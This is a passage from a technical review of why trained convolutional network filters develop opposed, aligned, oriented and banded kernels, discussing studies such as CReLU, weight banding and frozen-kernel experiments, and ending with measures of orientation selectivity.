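Opposed kernels use the sign of the edge, while aligned kernels use only its strength. Rectification therefore makes opposed kernels useful but not necessary. They should appear where one layer contains opposite filters and the next layer needs the signed map. Biases complicate the first equation only slightly. If both filters subtract the same small amount before rectifying, weak edges disappear and the rest become weaker but keep their signs.

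This reasoning doesn't apply within first-layer filters, because their inputs are colours, not rectified pairs. The correlation between colours in photographs better explains the aligned kernels in these filters.

### Opposite filters in AlexNet

Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, looked for such pairs. They scaled every filter in a layer to unit length and found, for each one, the filter with the most negative cosine similarity:

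$$\mu_i=\min_j\,\cos(w_i,w_j)$$

Here $w_i$ is a whole filter, with all its kernels. A value of −1 means the layer contains an exact negative of the filter.

In AlexNet's first layer, most filters had a partner that looked like their inverse, and the values of $\mu_i$ were centred well below zero. For random Gaussian filters, they were only slightly negative. The paper gives histograms without averages, but the random level can be estimated from the filter size. A first-layer filter has 363 weights, so cosines between random filters typically differ from zero by about 0.05, and the lowest of 95 is around −0.13.

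The pairing weakens with depth. In the histograms by Shang and colleagues, the plotted range extends to −1 in the first layer, −0.7 in the second, and only −0.4 or −0.5 in the other three. The centre of the distribution also moves towards zero. Some pairing could remain in the later layers, because their filters have many more weights, which brings chance values even closer to zero.

Random Gaussian filters are a weak control because trained filters are smooth, which gives them fewer ways to differ. If smoothness left only 20 independent directions, the most negative cosine among 96 random filters would be around −0.5.

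A second experiment avoids this problem. Shang and colleagues replaced ordinary rectification with CReLU, which outputs both $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ for every filter, so a filter no longer needs an opposite partner. They trained an AlexNet-like network on ImageNet with CReLU in its first four layers. The pairing disappeared from all four, and the values of $\mu_i$ matched the random ones. This is good evidence that rectification causes the pairs, because the network still learned from the same photographs.

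CReLU also helped most in the early layers. The error rate on ImageNet fell from 41.8 to 39.8 percent with CReLU in the first four layers, and extending it to seven or nine layers gave no further improvement. The CReLU networks had more weights than the original, so part of the gain may come from their size. Another variant kept only the absolute value $|z|$. Its error rate was 41.1 percent with four layers covered and 43.3 percent with nine, which suggests that deeper layers use the sign of $z$.

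### From opposite filters to opposed kernels

The explanation also requires the kernels applied to the channels of opposite filters to be opposed, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Shang and colleagues measured the correlation between the outgoing weights of the two halves of each CReLU pair. If the next layer used only the signed map, the two sets of weights would be exact negatives. The average correlation was 0.37 after the first layer, 0.46 after the third and 0.13 after the seventh, compared with 0.17, 0.12 and 0.08 for channels that did not form a pair.

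The outgoing weights are therefore related, but far from exact negatives. The figures appear to be absolute values, since Shang and colleagues treat 1 as the value for exact negatives. If so, the figures don't show whether the related weights are mostly opposed or mostly aligned. For kernels of equal strength, 73 percent of the squared weights would be in the part that acts on $e$ if the correlation were −0.46, and in the part that acts on $|e|$ if it were +0.46. The kernels that follow three of the seven layers are 1 by 1, so they have a sign but no direction.

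Another difficulty is that AlexNet's pairs are clearest in the first layer, whereas Frija-Altarac's bipolar filters come from the middle and deep layers of other networks. Deep filters can also have opposed channels without opposite filter pairs in earlier layers, because once a filter's kernels share an axis, random signs alone would point about half of them in each direction.

If rectification rather than chance explains the opposed channels, they should be the ones that come from opposite filters. Researchers could check this in VGG16 by finding the most nearly opposite filters in one layer and comparing the next layer's kernels applied to their outputs. Neither Shang and colleagues nor Frija-Altarac did so. In one of Tamura's AlexNets, two first-layer filters with nearly opposite stripes fed the same second-layer filters, which would suit this test, but Tamura did not compare the second-layer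 kernels.

Even a positive result would not explain why a filter's kernels share a common axis. The input channels of a 512-channel filter might form 256 opposite pairs, and the filter could use a differently oriented $g$ for each pair. The two kernels in each pair would then be opposed, but there would be no axis common to all the pairs.

### How photographs shape first-layer filters

Photographs contain much more coarse variation than fine detail, and this imbalance leaves a predictable mark on first-layer filters. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, began by applying principal component analysis to small image patches. For 3 by 3 patches in three colours, this gives 27 patterns $u_i$, ordered roughly from coarse to fine. They then measured how strongly the $K$ filters of a first layer respond to each pattern:

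$$e_i^2=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k^{\mathsf T}u_i)^2$$

The values for all the patterns form the layer's energy profile, which is nearly flat before training. After training, it peaks at intermediate frequencies and is almost the same in networks with different starting weights. The table gives correlations between the profiles of different networks. ResNet18 is a smaller network in the same family as ResNet50, and CelebA is a dataset of celebrity photographs.

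| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 from different random starts | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| VGG11 with true labels and with random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| VGG11 before and after training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

The third row shows that the profile doesn't depend on learning to recognise objects. Deep networks performed about as well when Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer at its random starting weights, so the usual profile isn't necessary for good performance either.

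To explain it, Chowers and Weiss analysed a simplified network with one convolutional layer, no rectification, and an output that averages over all positions and filters. Let $\lambda_i^2$ be the average squared amount of pattern $i$ in the image patches, and $r_i$ its correlation with the labels. Leaving out constants, each training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the amount $a_i$ of that pattern in the average filter as follows:

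$$a_i\;\rightarrow\;a_i+\eta\,(r_i-\lambda_i^2a_i)$$

Starting from zero, repeating this $t$ times gives

$$a_i=\frac{r_i}{\lambda_i^2}\Big[1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t\Big]$$

A small patch reveals almost nothing about the label, so $r_i$ consists mainly of chance correlations, whose typical size is proportional to $\lambda_i$. The profile is then proportional to

$$\frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t}{\lambda_i}$$

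Common patterns grow first because they produce larger updates. They also stop growing first, and at a lower level, because a small amount of a common pattern already has a large effect on the output. With a learning rate of 0.001 and three imaginary patterns, the formula gives:

| Training steps | Coarse pattern ($\lambda^2=100$) | Medium pattern ($\lambda^2=1$) | Fine pattern ($\lambda^2=0.01$) |
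|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 6.32 |

The medium pattern dominates only at the intermediate stage. With unlimited training, the profile becomes proportional to $1/\lambda_i$. This is called whitening, because it cancels the imbalance between coarse and fine patterns in the images. Real networks whiten only partially. Colour values ten pixels apart have a correlation above 0.5 in the images, and the trained first layer reduces this to about 0.2 in its output.

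The formula matches real first layers well, with correlations of 0.90 for five ImageNet networks and 0.94 for VGG11 on CIFAR-10, although Chowers and Weiss chose the number of steps to give the best fit. When they strengthened one pattern in every image patch, the trained profile changed as the formula predicted. When they assigned labels according to the amount of one pattern, so that $r_i$ was no longer due to chance, true and random labels no longer led to similar profiles.

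The theory assumes that different patches in an image are uncorrelated, which is clearly false for photographs, but the fit suggests that this does little harm. The bigger limitation for explaining aligned and opposed channels is that every filter in the simplified network receives exactly the same update, so the filters become nearly identical apart from their random starting weights. Such a model can't produce a variety of orientations or pairs of opposite filters. The energy profile couldn't be used to detect these pairs either, because squaring gives a filter and its negative the same value. It also stays the same when filters are mixed by a rotation, so it doesn't show whether any single filter has one clear orientation.

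Still, the theory helps explain why gradients are common. In a preprint, Frija-Altarac and Toews point out that the three strongest patterns in natural images resemble a blur and two perpendicular gradients, the same three components that dominate trained kernels.

### Sharp edges and localised filters

The formula depends only on the correlations between pairs of pixels, and an image can have the same correlations as a photograph without having any sharp edges. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) tested whether edges matter. They generated smooth random images with Gaussian-distributed pixel values, then pushed the values towards two extremes, which created patches with sharp borders. They trained a network to distinguish images with fine patches from images with coarse ones.

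The network had 100 hidden units, each connected to every pixel, so nothing in its design favoured small filters. About half of the units still developed weights concentrated in one small region, and the rest developed wave-like patterns across the image. Ingrosso and Goldt measured the concentration with the inverse of the effective number $n_{\text{eff}}$, computed from single weights instead of a filter's gradients. This measure is high when a few weights dominate.

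As a control, they trained the same network on Gaussian images with the same correlations between pixels but no sharp borders. All the units developed wave-like patterns, and none became localised. The timing also suggests that the sharp borders matter. A theory based on an equivalent Gaussian model at first predicted the error of the network trained on sharp images, but its predictions began to fail just as the weights started to concentrate.

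Pairwise correlations can therefore explain the frequencies in a filter, but not why the filter is confined to a small area. This matters for AlexNet's 11 by 11 kernels, where stripes could run from edge to edge. It matters much less for 3 by 3 kernels, which are already small. The experiment also used single-channel synthetic images, so it offers no evidence about how kernels for different channels relate.

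### Does convolution itself favour oriented filters?

Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, attribute these filters to convolution itself rather than to the images. An oriented bandpass filter responds to stripes of a certain width at a certain angle, and Gabor functions are the standard example. When a kernel slides over a regular wave pattern, the output is the same wave multiplied by a number, so waves are the eigenfunctions of convolution. Waves extend across the whole image, but kernels are small. Multiplying a wave by a bell-shaped window makes it local, which produces a Gabor function. Hadji and Wildes conclude that such filters are the natural way for a convolutional layer to represent any input and should appear at every depth.

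The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Waves are eigenfunctions of every convolution, including one with random weights, so trained and untrained kernels share this property. Nine random 3 by 3 kernels will almost certainly represent every 3 by 3 patch as completely as nine Gabor functions.

Hadji and Wildes support the prediction by fitting Gabor-like functions to all the filters of AlexNet, ResNet50 and VGG16. Most errors were below 0.1 and many were below 0.01. In AlexNet, the median error was just under 0.04 in the first layer and under 0.02 in later ones. However, they did not fit random kernels for comparison, and the function has several adjustable parameters, many for a kernel with only nine weights.

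The errors are also hard to interpret without knowing the size of the weights. Under a common initialisation scheme, the weights in a layer with 512 input channels start with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so a fit of zero everywhere would have an error of only about 0.02. Unless Hadji and Wildes first scaled the weights in each kernel to a common magnitude, which they don't mention, small errors in deep layers may partly reflect small weights. A good fit also doesn't show that a kernel has an orientation, because a Gabor function with very wide stripes is almost a plain blur.

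Their other evidence is a 1986 result by Ralph Linsker, who obtained oriented filters from a layered model that received only random noise. His model used Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, whereas VGG16 used error-driven training. Random noise can also become correlated in later layers. Two neighbouring 3 by 3 blurs share six of their nine pixels, so their outputs have a correlation of 0.67 even if the pixels are unrelated. Overlapping filters can thus create some of the structure that photographs would otherwise supply.

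The experiments on images are stronger evidence, because they hold the network fixed and change the data. Chowers and Weiss changed the filters' profile by changing the patches, and Ingrosso and Goldt obtained localised filters without convolution, but only from images with sharp borders. Gavrikov and Keuper's survey supports the same conclusion, since its GAN discriminators are convolutional but have almost random kernels. Architecture probably contributes through small kernels and overlapping inputs, but convolution alone isn't enough to produce oriented filters.

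### Horizontal bands in the last layers

Training data and network design both affect the vertical filters that Frija-Altarac found in the deepest layers. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) described a closely related pattern in the last convolutional layers of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19. When they reduced each filter's input channels to three groups and displayed these as red, green and blue, nearly every filter appeared as a stack of horizontal stripes.

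Horizontal bands form when the weights change from top to bottom but hardly from left to right, so they correspond to vertical gradients. Frija-Altarac writes that rotating the training images makes the banding horizontal, but the rotation makes the gradients horizontal and the bands vertical.

To find the cause, Petrov and colleagues trained a simple network on ImageNet and changed one feature at a time. The original version ended with global average pooling, which replaces each channel with its average over all 49 positions and so discards spatial information.

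| Change to the simple network | Bands in the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|
| None | Horizontal |
| Training images rotated by 90 degrees | Vertical |
| Global average pooling removed | None |
| Averaging along each row only | None, but clear bands one layer earlier |

The bands rotated with the images, so their direction comes from the photographs. An effect of the image border would have stayed fixed. Photographs have a consistent top and bottom, with sky usually above ground, but objects can face left or right. Vertical position is therefore more informative than horizontal position.

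The second change suggests why the information ends up in the weights. If the final average discards position, the preceding layers can preserve it by recording which features lie above which others. Without the average, the classifier can use positions directly. AlexNet has no such average, and it has no bands. The fourth row of the table, which also surprised Petrov and colleagues, is harder to explain because averaging along rows preserves vertical position and should have made bands unnecessary everywhere.

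They repeated the rotation and the removal of pooling in InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19. Rotation turned the bands in all three networks. Removing the pooling eliminated the bands in InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but not in VGG19. Standard VGG networks don't average over all positions before classifying, so losing position information at the end can't fully explain their bands. Because VGG16 has almost the same design as VGG19, these results are good evidence that the photographs influence VGG16's vertical filters, but they leave the influence of pooling doubtful.

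Banding is also compatible with opposed channels. Stripes of different colours mean that different groups of input channels have their largest weights at different heights, so their vertical gradients can be opposite, as with windows and wheels in the car detector. Alsallakh and colleagues found that the average kernel in deep VGG layers is close to symmetric, so upward and downward gradients probably balance across the layer. But banding doesn't require every filter to contain both kinds of gradient, and Petrov and colleagues did not analyse signs.

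### Which explanation covers which observation

| Observation | Best explanation so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Red, green and blue kernels usually agree | Correlated colours in photographs | No count of aligned filters in VGG16 or ResNet50 |
| First layers favour intermediate frequencies | Pairwise correlations in image patches | Doesn't determine the orientation of single filters |
| Large filters respond to a small area | Sharp edges in images | Tested only on synthetic images |
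| Early layers contain opposite filters | Rectification | Measured in AlexNet and a similar network |
| Deep filters contain opposed kernels | Rectification, or random signs along a shared axis | No test of which channels are opposed |
| The deepest filters are vertical | The vertical layout of photographs | Role of pooling in VGG networks |
| Middle-layer filters each have their own axis | None established | Size of the effect unknown |

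Only rectification directly predicts opposed signs. The other explanations concern frequency, size or orientation, and would work equally well if all the kernels in a filter had the same sign.

Two findings about connections between layers might explain the last row. Curve detectors in InceptionV1 receive their strongest input from units with similar orientations, and VGG16's kernels tend to be parallel to the filters that feed them. If both tendencies hold in the same network, a filter's strongest kernels would all take input from similarly oriented channels and lie along that orientation. These kernels would then share an axis, and rectification could account for some of the opposed signs along it. But the two findings come from different networks and use different measures of orientation.

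## How much of a network's accuracy depends on this structure?

Trained weights can share a pattern that the network doesn't need for accuracy. Networks still classify images well when every kernel is limited to a blur and a gradient, when the spatial kernels keep their random starting values, or when all the kernels in a filter are copies of one pattern. None of these experiments directly tests whether accuracy depends on a filter's kernels having a common axis.

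### Kernels limited to a blur and a gradient

Frija-Altarac replaced ordinary convolutional layers with layers that build each kernel from a chosen set of the nine cosine patterns and learn only how much of each pattern to use. With all nine patterns, such a layer is equivalent to an ordinary one. The table gives the accuracy of VGG16 and of ResNet20, a small ResNet, after training from scratch on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

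| Patterns available to every kernel | VGG16 | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|
| DC only | 32.5% | 43.0% |
| DC and two gradients | 66.6% | 62.8% |
| The same plus the saddle | 68.2% | 64.1% |
| The same plus two line detectors | 71.6% | 66.8% |
| All but the finest pattern | 72.9% | 67.6% |
| All nine | 73.0% | 68.1% |

The networks in the second row have a third of the usual weights per kernel and reach 91 and 92 percent of the unrestricted networks' accuracy. However, VGG16's error rate rises from 27.0 to 33.4 percent, an increase of almost a quarter. Frija-Altarac used the training settings that worked best for the unrestricted network, so the restricted ones might do slightly better with settings chosen for them.

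Frija-Altarac also removed the patterns in the opposite order, starting with the DC component. VGG16's accuracy was 65.7 percent without the DC component and 53.5 percent when both gradients were also removed. With only the finest pattern left, a small checkerboard, accuracy was 2.7 percent, not far above the 1 percent expected from guessing.

The six finer patterns alone therefore give 73 percent of full accuracy, and the three coarse ones alone give 91 percent. These figures add up to far more than 100 percent, so they aren't shares of the accuracy, although the thesis's abstract says the components "account for" it in these proportions. The finer patterns can do much of what the coarse ones do, probably in part because rectification and pooling turn fine detail into a coarse signal. For example, rectifying a line detector's output and averaging it over a neighbourhood measures how much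 fine texture is there. The coarse patterns are still more useful for the same number of weights, since the six coarsest reach 71.6 percent accuracy and the six finest reach 53.5 percent.

On ImageNet, Frija-Altarac instead started with trained networks, deleted all but the coarsest patterns from every 3 by 3 kernel, and retrained the coefficients of the remaining patterns for eight passes through the training images. Accuracy fell sharply after the deletion, but the networks regained most of the loss in the first pass. In the thesis, ResNet50 recovered to 92 percent of its original accuracy with only the DC and gradient components, and VGG16 to 94 percent. The two figures are swapped in the shorter preprint by Frija-Altarac and Toews, but this hardly affects the conclusion. The ResNet50 test is the milder one, because the 3 by 3 kernels hold only about 11 million of the network's 26 million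 weights.

These results support the use of gradient plots, since the plotted components (with the DC axis included) are enough to achieve most of the accuracy. They don't show whether a filter's gradients are aligned across input channels, because the restriction applies to each kernel separately. A filter with 512 input channels could still have 512 gradients in unrelated directions.

### Building an oriented kernel from random ones

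An ordinary convolution combines neighbouring positions and different channels in one operation. Guth and Ménard point out that this makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. One way to separate the two contributions is to leave the spatial kernels at their random starting values and train only the 1 by 1 layers that mix channels.

This works better than one might expect, and Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, explain why. If a 1 by 1 layer directly follows a spatial layer, the two are equivalent to a single convolution whose kernels are weighted sums of the original ones. Take three arbitrary kernels with three weights each:

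$$r_1=(1,-2,3)\qquad r_2=(0,2,-1)\qquad r_3=(2,2,0)$$

None of them is a clean edge detector, but

$$r_1+2r_2-r_3=(-1,0,1)$$

Reversing the signs of the three multipliers gives the opposite edge detector, $(1,0,-1)$, and the multipliers 2/3, 1 and 1/6 give the blur $(1,1,1)$. Three linearly independent kernels can be combined to produce any kernel with three weights. Producing any 3 by 3 kernel requires nine independent kernels, and producing any 9 by 9 kernel requires 81.

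Gavrikov and Keuper first froze the spatial kernels of standard networks and trained everything else. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 and three other networks with 1 by 1 layers after their spatial layers lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy compared with full training, while networks without such layers lost at least 16. On ImageNet, networks with these layers lost 3 to 8 points, and ResNet-18, which lacks them, lost 35.

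The ResNet-50 result comes closest to a direct test of bipolar filters. The kernels in its frozen 3 by 3 filters align only by chance, yet the network loses at most about 8 points on ImageNet, so most of its accuracy doesn't depend on alignment in the stored 3 by 3 weights. The trained 1 by 1 layers could still recreate something similar by combining many random filters into an oriented response. This is hard to check because, with rectification between the layers, the combination no longer reduces to a single filter with measurable coherence.

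To avoid this complication, Gavrikov and Keuper modified ResNet-18d, a variant of ResNet-18, by adding a 1 by 1 layer directly after each spatial layer, with no rectification in between. They also varied the number of spatial filters. The table gives ImageNet accuracy from single runs.

| Spatial filters per output channel | Spatial kernels random and frozen | Spatial kernels trained |
|---|---|---|
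| Original network, no added layer | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| 1 | 61.3% | 71.8% |
| 8 | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| 64 | 72.5% | 71.9% |

The frozen layer in the last row can represent everything an ordinary layer can, including perfectly aligned filters, which makes its result less surprising. A filter with $C$ input channels has $9C$ weights, so $9C$ random filters are enough to build any filter exactly. In a layer that also has $C$ output channels, that is nine random filters per output channel, and the frozen layer has 64.

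The row with one random filter per output channel is more informative, because the possible combinations then cover only a ninth of the dimensions, and the best match to any particular filter captures on average a ninth of its squared weights. The network can't reproduce most of the filters that ordinary training would find, but it still classifies 61.3 percent of images correctly. That is 10 points below the trained version, and the gap could come from a lack of alignment, smoothness, or anything else that the random filters can't supply.

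When Gavrikov and Keuper repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with kernels of 5 by 5, 7 by 7 and 9 by 9, the frozen networks fell further behind the trained ones in accuracy, though they caught up once they had enough random filters. Building a larger kernel takes more random ones. Trained large kernels also vary mostly near the centre, while combinations of random kernels vary equally everywhere and don't form sharp patterns there. This difference is barely visible at 3 by 3.

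### Which fixed kernels work

Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, also tried the reverse, freezing the channel mixing and training only the spatial kernels. They gave each input channel of a ResNet nine 3 by 3 kernels, followed by a 1 by 1 layer that mixes the channels. Training only the 1 by 1 weights came close to training everything, on ImageNet as well as CIFAR, and the gap closed as they widened the networks. Training only the spatial kernels did far worse, partly because there are far fewer spatial weights to train. With 512 input and 512 output channels, such a layer has 41,472 spatial weights and 2,359,296 mixing weights.

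Accuracy dropped considerably when every input channel had the same nine random kernels. Cazenavette and colleagues attribute this to the kernels' narrower range of frequencies. But nine linearly independent kernels can be combined into any 3 by 3 kernel, even if every channel uses the same nine, as long as no rectification precedes the mixing. The problem may instead be in training. If the nine kernels happen to be nearly linearly dependent, some patterns require very large multipliers, and every channel that shares the set has the same difficulty.

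Accuracy fell further when every kernel was a plain blur. It collapsed when each kernel passed on only the central pixel, because those layers could no longer compare neighbouring positions.

The restriction is more severe in ConvMixer, a depthwise network with one 8 by 8 kernel per channel. Even there, random kernels reduced ImageNet accuracy only slightly. Smoothing these kernels didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary images and made the network more resistant to deliberately misleading ones. ConvMixers with random kernels also learned to undo a fixed scrambling of an image's pixels almost as well as fully trained ones. A network can therefore move information across an image without trained gradient kernels.

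Hand-chosen kernels can do better than random ones. *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (Linse, Barth and Martinetz, 2024) modifies ResNet18 so that all its spatial layers use the same 16 fixed edge kernels. The kernels have horizontal, vertical and diagonal orientations, and some are inverted copies of others. Each kernel's weights sum to zero. Each spatial layer rectifies its output and passes it to a trained 1 by 1 layer. The resulting network, PFNet18, has 13 percent of ResNet18's weights.

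| Dataset | PFNet18 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (mixed objects) | 65.6% | 57.2% |
| Flowers102 | 80.7% | 73.4% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 75.5% | 73.3% |
| Stanford Cars | 77.1% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 94.3% |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 53.0% | 58.5% |

Most of these datasets are small, which favours a network with few weights. PFNet18 also benefits from a blur that Linse and colleagues added to its skip connections where the resolution halves. Without the blur, PFNet18's accuracy on Flowers102 is 72.4 percent, slightly below ResNet18's. ResNet18 with the same blur reaches 74.4 percent.

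On Flowers102, replacing the edge kernels with 16 random ones lowered accuracy from 80.7 to 74.0 percent. Training the kernels as well hardly changed either result. Networks that started from edge kernels reached 80.1 percent and those that started from random ones reached 74.5, so training didn't produce equally useful shapes from a random start. Removing the rectification after the edge kernels lowered accuracy to 75.2 percent.

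After the first layer, PFNet18 assigns the 16 kernels to the channels in a fixed order. If a layer has 512 input channels, each kernel applies to the same 32 of them for every output channel. To favour one orientation, an output channel must give little weight to most of its inputs. PFNet18's results suggest that this constraint does little harm to accuracy on small datasets, but they don't show how the trained 1 by 1 weights vary across orientations.

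### Copies within a filter

Haase and Amthor tested networks in which all the kernels of a filter must be copies of one blueprint, differing only in sign and strength. Each filter then needs fewer weights, so the network can be made deeper or wider without increasing the total. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer ResNet with blueprint layers reached 70.8 percent accuracy, compared with 67.7 percent for an ordinary 20-layer ResNet with slightly more weights. On ImageNet, a 68-layer blueprint network was 9.5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary 10-layer one of similar size.

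These comparisons show that blueprint layers use weights efficiently, but the networks compared differ in depth as well as in their kernels. On ImageNet, a blueprint ResNet-34 was about as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-18, which has roughly five times as many weights. If extra depth helps blueprint networks as it does ordinary ones, then a blueprint network must lose some accuracy compared with an ordinary network of the same depth.

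In another experiment, Haase and Amthor kept the design fixed and used Stanford Dogs, a collection of photographs of dog breeds. Blueprint layers raised VGG-16's accuracy from 60.5 to 62.4 percent and DenseNet-121's from 56.9 to 59.4. This shows that VGG-16 can do without the variation among a filter's kernels that a single blueprint can't capture, which is about half of the total in ordinary trained networks. It doesn't show that blueprint layers are better in general, because having fewer weights can reduce overfitting on a small dataset.

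They also compared copies within a filter with copies across filters. MobileNetV1, a compact network for phones, applies a depthwise layer first and a 1 by 1 layer second. Leaving aside the rectification between them, the kernel for input channel $m$ in filter $n$ is

$$F^{(n)}_m=w_{n,m}\,B'_m$$

so every filter uses the same pattern $B'_m$ for a given input channel, and the kernels within one filter can point in different directions. A blueprint layer has $B^{(n)}$ in place of $B'_m$, so the pattern belongs to the filter. Reversing the order of MobileNetV1's layers turns one arrangement into the other without adding weights. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 71.5 percent on ImageNet, from 73.4 to 75.7 on CIFAR-100 and from 51.6 to 59.1 on Stanford Dogs.

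This looks like evidence for agreement within filters, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Haase and Amthor note that because MobileNetV1 alternates depthwise and 1 by 1 layers, reversing their order changes little in the middle of the network and matters mainly near the input. They also removed the normalisation and rectification after the 1 by 1 layers, which could affect accuracy.

### Opposite pairs

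Other designs build in filters with opposite signs. In *Building Correlations Between Filters in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Chen and Kwong report that some normally trained filters were opposites of each other, and others were rotated, scaled or shifted copies. They then tied filters into pairs with these relations and trained each pair jointly. In a further version, the network learns the relation between the filters in each pair.

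Wang and colleagues recommend placing opposite and rotated pairs near the input. Their example for CIFAR-10 has 25 opposite pairs and 12 rotated pairs for each of the three colours. The two kernels in a pair receive the same colour and belong to different filters, so the design doesn't determine whether a filter's red, green and blue kernels agree.

CReLU gives every filter a second, opposite output channel, and the next layer can likewise combine the two channels with aligned or opposed kernels. Neither design tests whether accuracy depends on opposed kernels within a filter.

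### An experiment that would test alignment

A direct test would break the alignment in a trained network while preserving everything else about each kernel. Shuffling kernels among filters works well as a baseline for coherence but isn't suitable for this test, because it would also change which input channels each filter weights most strongly. Accuracy would then probably collapse whether or not alignment matters.

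Turning only the gradients avoids this. Write each kernel as

$$W_{o,c}=R_{o,c}+|g_{o,c}|\,G(\phi_{o,c})$$

where $G(\phi)$ is a gradient pattern of unit length pointing in direction $\phi$, and $R_{o,c}$ is the rest of the kernel. The experiment would add an angle $\alpha$ to $\phi_{o,c}$, chosen in one of three ways:

| Choice of $\alpha$ | Common axis within the filter | Pattern of aligned and opposed channels |
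|---|---|---|
| One random angle for the whole filter | kept | kept |
| 0 or 180 degrees at random for each kernel | kept | scrambled |
| A separate random angle for each kernel | lost | lost |

All three versions leave each kernel's DC component, gradient strength, finer structure and β² unchanged. They also change the gradients by the same average squared amount, $2|g_{o,c}|^2$. If accuracy fell further with separate angles than with one angle per filter, the difference couldn't come from larger changes to the individual kernels. The 0-or-180-degree version would test whether the signs matter, though it also preserves any match with the axes of the preceding layer, which the other two destroy.

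Turning every gradient at once would probably ruin the network in all three cases. It would be better to change one layer at a time, starting with a small fraction of its filters. In ResNet50, the batch normalisation averages would have to be recomputed after each change. Some layers may be useless for this test, because Zhang, Bengio and Singer, cited by Gavrikov and Keuper, found that certain layers of a trained network can be reset to random weights with little loss of accuracy. Resetting each layer first would identify them.

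This test would measure how much a finished network relies on alignment. Whether a network could learn equally well without it is a separate question, which requires training from scratch with kernels of the form

$$W_{o,c}=d_{o,c}\,B+t_{o,c}\,G(\theta)$$

The network would learn $d_{o,c}$ and $t_{o,c}$, either of which could be positive or negative, while $\theta$ would be fixed at a random value before training. One version would use a single $\theta$ for each filter and another a separate $\theta$ for each kernel, so both would learn two numbers per kernel. For comparison, existing results for VGG16 on CIFAR-100 are 32.5 percent accuracy with blurs alone and 66.6 percent with freely chosen gradients. If the version with one axis per filter were clearly more accurate than the other, that would be evidence that alignment itself helps. Equal accuracy would suggest that alignment is a by-product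 of training.

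## What can the weights tell us about what a unit detects?

In the first layer, a filter's weights largely determine what its unit detects, because the input channels are red, green and blue. In deeper layers, the same weights can produce very different detectors, depending on what the input channels represent. Orientation selectivity describes how a unit responds to images, so it is not the same as a common axis among the filter's kernels.

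### Oriented weights, unselective unit

A layer might have four input channels that detect fine stripes at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. Each channel is 1 where its stripes are present and 0 elsewhere. A filter applies the same kernel to all four channels. This kernel is the edge detector $E$ with 1 added to every weight, so its columns are 0, 1 and 2. All four gradients point to the right, so the coherence is 1.

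If stripes at one of these angles fill the patch, one channel is 1 everywhere and the others are 0. The response is then the sum of the kernel's weights, which is 9 for every angle, so the unit is not selective for the orientation of stripes at all. Its gradient affects only where in the patch it responds most strongly to stripes. The response is 6 when stripes fill only the right column and 0 when they fill only the left.

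Suppose another filter applies the blur $B$ to the channel for vertical stripes and $-B$ to the other three. None of its kernels has a gradient, so the filter has no axis. But it is perfectly selective, because after rectification it outputs 1 for vertical stripes and 0 for the rest.

InceptionV1 contains filters with oriented weights on channels that are mostly unoriented. Its high-low frequency detectors respond where fine texture borders a smooth area. According to *Visualizing Weights*, channels for fine texture usually excite such a unit on one side of the patch and inhibit it on the other, and channels for smooth areas do the reverse. The filter is therefore bipolar, but the unit is selective for the direction of the border, not for the orientation of lines within the texture. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a later unit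 that responds to a person beside an animal. Human detectors excite it on one side and inhibit it on the other, while other units, mainly dog detectors, inhibit it on the human side.

These units also suggest another reason why deep filters have opposed kernels. A filter that compares two kinds of feature on two sides of a patch needs opposed kernels, even if the preceding layer has no pairs of opposite filters.

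### Scoring a tuning curve

Measuring selectivity requires showing the unit stripes or edges at a series of angles and recording its tuning curve. Suppose the responses at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees are 8, 5, 2 and 5. The orientation selectivity index, in the form that *A Bayes-Markov Neuromorphic Model of Cortical Orientation Selectivity* (2026) uses, compares the preferred angle with the one perpendicular to it:

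$$\mathrm{OSI}=\frac{R_{\text{pref}}-R_{\text{orth}}}{R_{\text{pref}}+R_{\text{orth}}}=\frac{8-2}{8+2}=0.6$$

Circular variance uses the whole curve and doubles the angles, as coherence does:

$$V=1-\frac{\big|\sum_k r_k\,e^{2i\theta_k}\big|}{\sum_k r_k}=1-\frac{8-2}{20}=0.7$$

The responses at 45 and 135 degrees cancel in the numerator because their doubled angles are opposite. More selective units have a higher index and a lower circular variance. A perfectly selective unit has an index of 1 and, as *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (2023) explains, a circular variance of 0.

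| Responses at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° | Selectivity index | Circular variance |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 5, 2, 5 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| 8, 2, 2, 2 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| 8, 0, 8, 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two units have the same index, although the second has a much sharper peak. *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images* (2017), a study of neurons in the visual cortex, counted a cell as orientation selective if its circular variance was below 0.6 and as unselective if it was above 0.75. By these thresholds, the second unit is selective and the first falls between them.

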